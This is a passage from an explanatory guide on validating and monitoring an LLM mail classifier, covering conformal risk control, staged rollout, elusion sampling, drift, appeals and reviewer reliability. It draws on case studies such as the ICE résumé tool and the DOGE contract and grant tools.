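A related method, from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), can limit misses directly. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives control of the false negative rate as one of its uses. The mailbox classifier would need to return a score, so that lowering the threshold flags more messages and never causes a new miss. Suppose the company wants to miss at most 2% of urgent messages and has *n* = 300 of them for calibration. It lowers the threshold until the number of misses *m* satisfies

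(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ 0.02.

The method allows five misses, because (5 + 1)/301 is 1.99%. The added 1 counts the next urgent message as a miss, as a precaution. This guarantees that the chance of missing the next urgent message is at most 2%, averaged over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. With an unlucky set, the true rate can be higher. The method also doesn't limit false alarms, so the threshold might flag several thousand messages a month.

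Both guarantees require future messages to resemble the calibration set. Jung and colleagues assume that calibration and future messages are drawn independently from the same population. Conformal risk control requires the slightly weaker condition of exchangeability, which, as *NL2RCtrl* (2026) explains, means that reordering the calibration cases and the future case would not change their joint probability. If the company calibrates on complaints about heaters and then launches a battery-powered vacuum cleaner, neither condition holds.

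Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from some chatbots and tested on answers from others, and still met the target in more than 90% of splits. That is encouraging for small changes of population, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee the same result for a product that the calibration set doesn't contain. The guarantees also concern agreement with human labels, even when those labels are wrong.

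### Launching in stages

Before acting on the classifier's labels, the company can run it on live mail for a month and only record its decisions, while the clerks go on sorting as before. This tests the whole pipeline on current messages, including formats and products that the archive lacks, and a mistake by the classifier harms nobody. Like the annotators of the archive, the clerks shouldn't see the classifier's labels. Someone then reads every message on which the clerks and the classifier disagree, along with a random sample of the others.

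Such a trial can catch simple errors that affect many cases. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* describes a tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used to scan recruits' résumés. Two sources told NBC News that it placed applicants with no police background among former officers, who needed only four weeks of online training. If that account is right, checking a few dozen of the tool's decisions against the résumés before acting on them would probably have exposed the fault.

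Next, the company lets the classifier act on part of the mail, such as all messages about kettles, while a clerk still reads every day the kettle messages it marks ROUTINE. A random tenth of all mail would be more representative, but a single product is easier to supervise. Before this stage begins, the company writes down the conditions for stopping it, such as two missed injuries in a week or twice the expected number of alerts.

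Once the system is in full use, the company keeps a switch that sends all mail back to the clerks. The switch is useful only if some clerks still know how to sort the mail, so a few should do it regularly. The company also stores each message with its label, the model version and the version of the criteria. If it discovers in June that a prompt change in May broke the rule about closed cases, it can find the affected messages and classify them again.

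There should also be a way to reverse individual decisions. OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so users don't have to wait for the check, but OpenAI can still intervene if it finds unsafe content. Checking afterwards suits actions that someone can reverse. An insurer's automatic refusal is harder to undo once the customer has cancelled an operation, so a person should approve the refusal before the insurer sends it.

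### Sampling the messages nobody flagged

In a lawsuit, each side has to hand over its relevant documents, and software often decides which documents anyone reads. Lawyers can look for relevant documents that the software missed by using an elusion test, which checks a random sample of the documents it set aside. Sidley, a law firm, describes a patent case about a fan worn around the neck, in which the parties disputed missing emails. A court-supervised order required the plaintiff to redo part of its search and run an elusion test. The sample included both documents that matched no search term and documents that reviewers had read and judged irrelevant. The mailbox's sample should likewise include referred messages that a person dismissed as ROUTINE.

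If the company reads a random 1,000 of the month's 19,414 unflagged messages and finds no missed injuries, then by the rule of three there could still be about 58 among all the unflagged messages, which would put recall at only 77%. The actual number of missed injuries is ten, so a monthly sample of this size would contain one about every second month.

A clean sample is therefore likely, and the company must not keep drawing samples until it gets one. With ten misses in the pile, each sample of 1,000 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them, and three samples have a 94% chance of including at least one clean one. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) reports a similar weakness in legal reviews, where most rules for stopping one common type of review lack valid statistical guarantees.

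Adding up the monthly samples gives a better estimate. After a year the company has read 12,000 unflagged messages and found, say, six injuries. If the miss rate was steady, that suggests about ten misses a month, with a Wilson interval from 4 to 21. If the company needs an answer sooner, it can take a larger share of its sample from messages classified with low confidence and weight the results, as it did when it built the archive.

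The elusion rate alone makes the results look better than they are. In the mailbox it is only 0.05%, even though one urgent message in 20 is lost. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, the manual for a widely used review program, recommends a test that samples from all the documents and also reports recall. ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, warns that sampling only the discard pile can make recall look too high.

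### Drift and appeals

The monthly sample is slow to reveal changes, so the company also watches measures that don't need labels. These include the share of messages flagged, referred or given an unreadable answer, the average confidence, the length of messages and the products they mention. The company can also track how often a second model disagrees with the classifier.

The classifier flags about 135 messages a week. If messages arrived independently, chance alone would keep the number between about 112 and 158 in 95% of weeks. A week with 200 could mean that the provider has changed the model, that a forum post has taught customers how to get flagged, or that a heater is catching fire. The weekly regression suite helps tell these causes apart because its inputs stay the same. If its results haven't changed, the incoming messages probably have, and someone should read the extra ones that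 day.

The number of flagged messages can stay the same even when the classifier is missing more injuries. Suppose the new vacuum cleaner causes 40 injuries a month and the classifier misses every one because customers write that the battery "vented". The average number of missed injuries in the monthly sample would still rise from about 0.5 to 2.6. The company should also take larger samples for new products in their first months, and recalibrate its thresholds once it has labelled enough messages about them.

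The people affected can find errors too, if they know about the decision. The company could answer every ROUTINE message with "We'll reply within a week. If anyone has been hurt, press here." The customer with the burned hand can then correct the label within minutes. The refund customer can press it as well, which takes a minute of the officer's time.

Appeals don't measure the error rate, because people who are too ill, too busy or unaware of the decision don't appeal. A marketplace may receive 50 appeals against 10,000 removed listings and uphold 40. At least 40 removals were then wrong, but the true number could be far higher. A fall in appeals may only mean that the form has become harder to find. Someone who didn't make the original decision should handle each appeal, and confirmed errors should go into the regression suite.

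### The limits of human review

Referral relies on a person getting the referred cases right, but people often disagree on these cases. Jung and colleagues collected several human judgments on each chatbot comparison they tested. On average, 90% of annotators sided with the majority in the cases their method decided, compared with 82% in those it refused. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that 13 LLMs disagreed with one another far more on texts that divided human coders. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), GPT-5.2 differed from the human consensus on 3 of 79 clear cases and on 6 of 21 where the annotators were unsure. In such cases, the reviewer may need to phone the customer, since rereading the message won't add any facts.

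Reviewers also tire and begin to defer to the machine. Of the 400 referred messages, 396 are ROUTINE. Someone who sees the suggested label first and finds it right 99 times in 100 will soon approve it at a glance. Hiding the label until the reviewer has chosen one prevents this, but each message then takes longer. The company also has to give reviewers enough time. If referrals suddenly rise from 400 messages to 4,000 and nobody adds staff, the reviewers can only skim them.

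Two US government projects show that a human step may guarantee little. In March 2025 a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) built an LLM tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code, which gave the model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and told it to spare "direct patient care", without explaining how the department works or which contracts the law requires. The tool labelled more than 2,000 contracts "MUNCHABLE". It valued over a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000.

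The engineer acknowledged mistakes and said no contract ended without human review and staff later corrected the wrong values. The department described several rounds of review by its experts. But employees told ProPublica that, in a round of cuts before the tool existed, they sometimes had only hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. Reviewers working under such limits would struggle to correct a bad list. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the listed contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device for cancer research, though this doesn't establish that the tool caused the cancellations.

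DOGE staff also used ChatGPT to decide which humanities grants were related to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of them testified that he hadn't defined the term in his prompts and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted it, the Miami Herald reports. More than 1,400 grants lost their funding. In May 2026 a federal court ordered the government to reinstate them, according to the law firm Feldesman's summary, *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026). The court found that the government had discriminated based on viewpoint and that DOGE had no authority to end the grants, so a clear definition and an accurate classifier would not have made the terminations lawful. It took a lawsuit and about 13 months to get that order.

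The company can test its reviewers by planting old messages with known labels among the referred ones. If they recognise 40 of 50 planted injury reports, their recall is about 80%, with a confidence interval from 67% to 89%. At that rate, they would catch about three of the four injury reports that the classifier refers each month.
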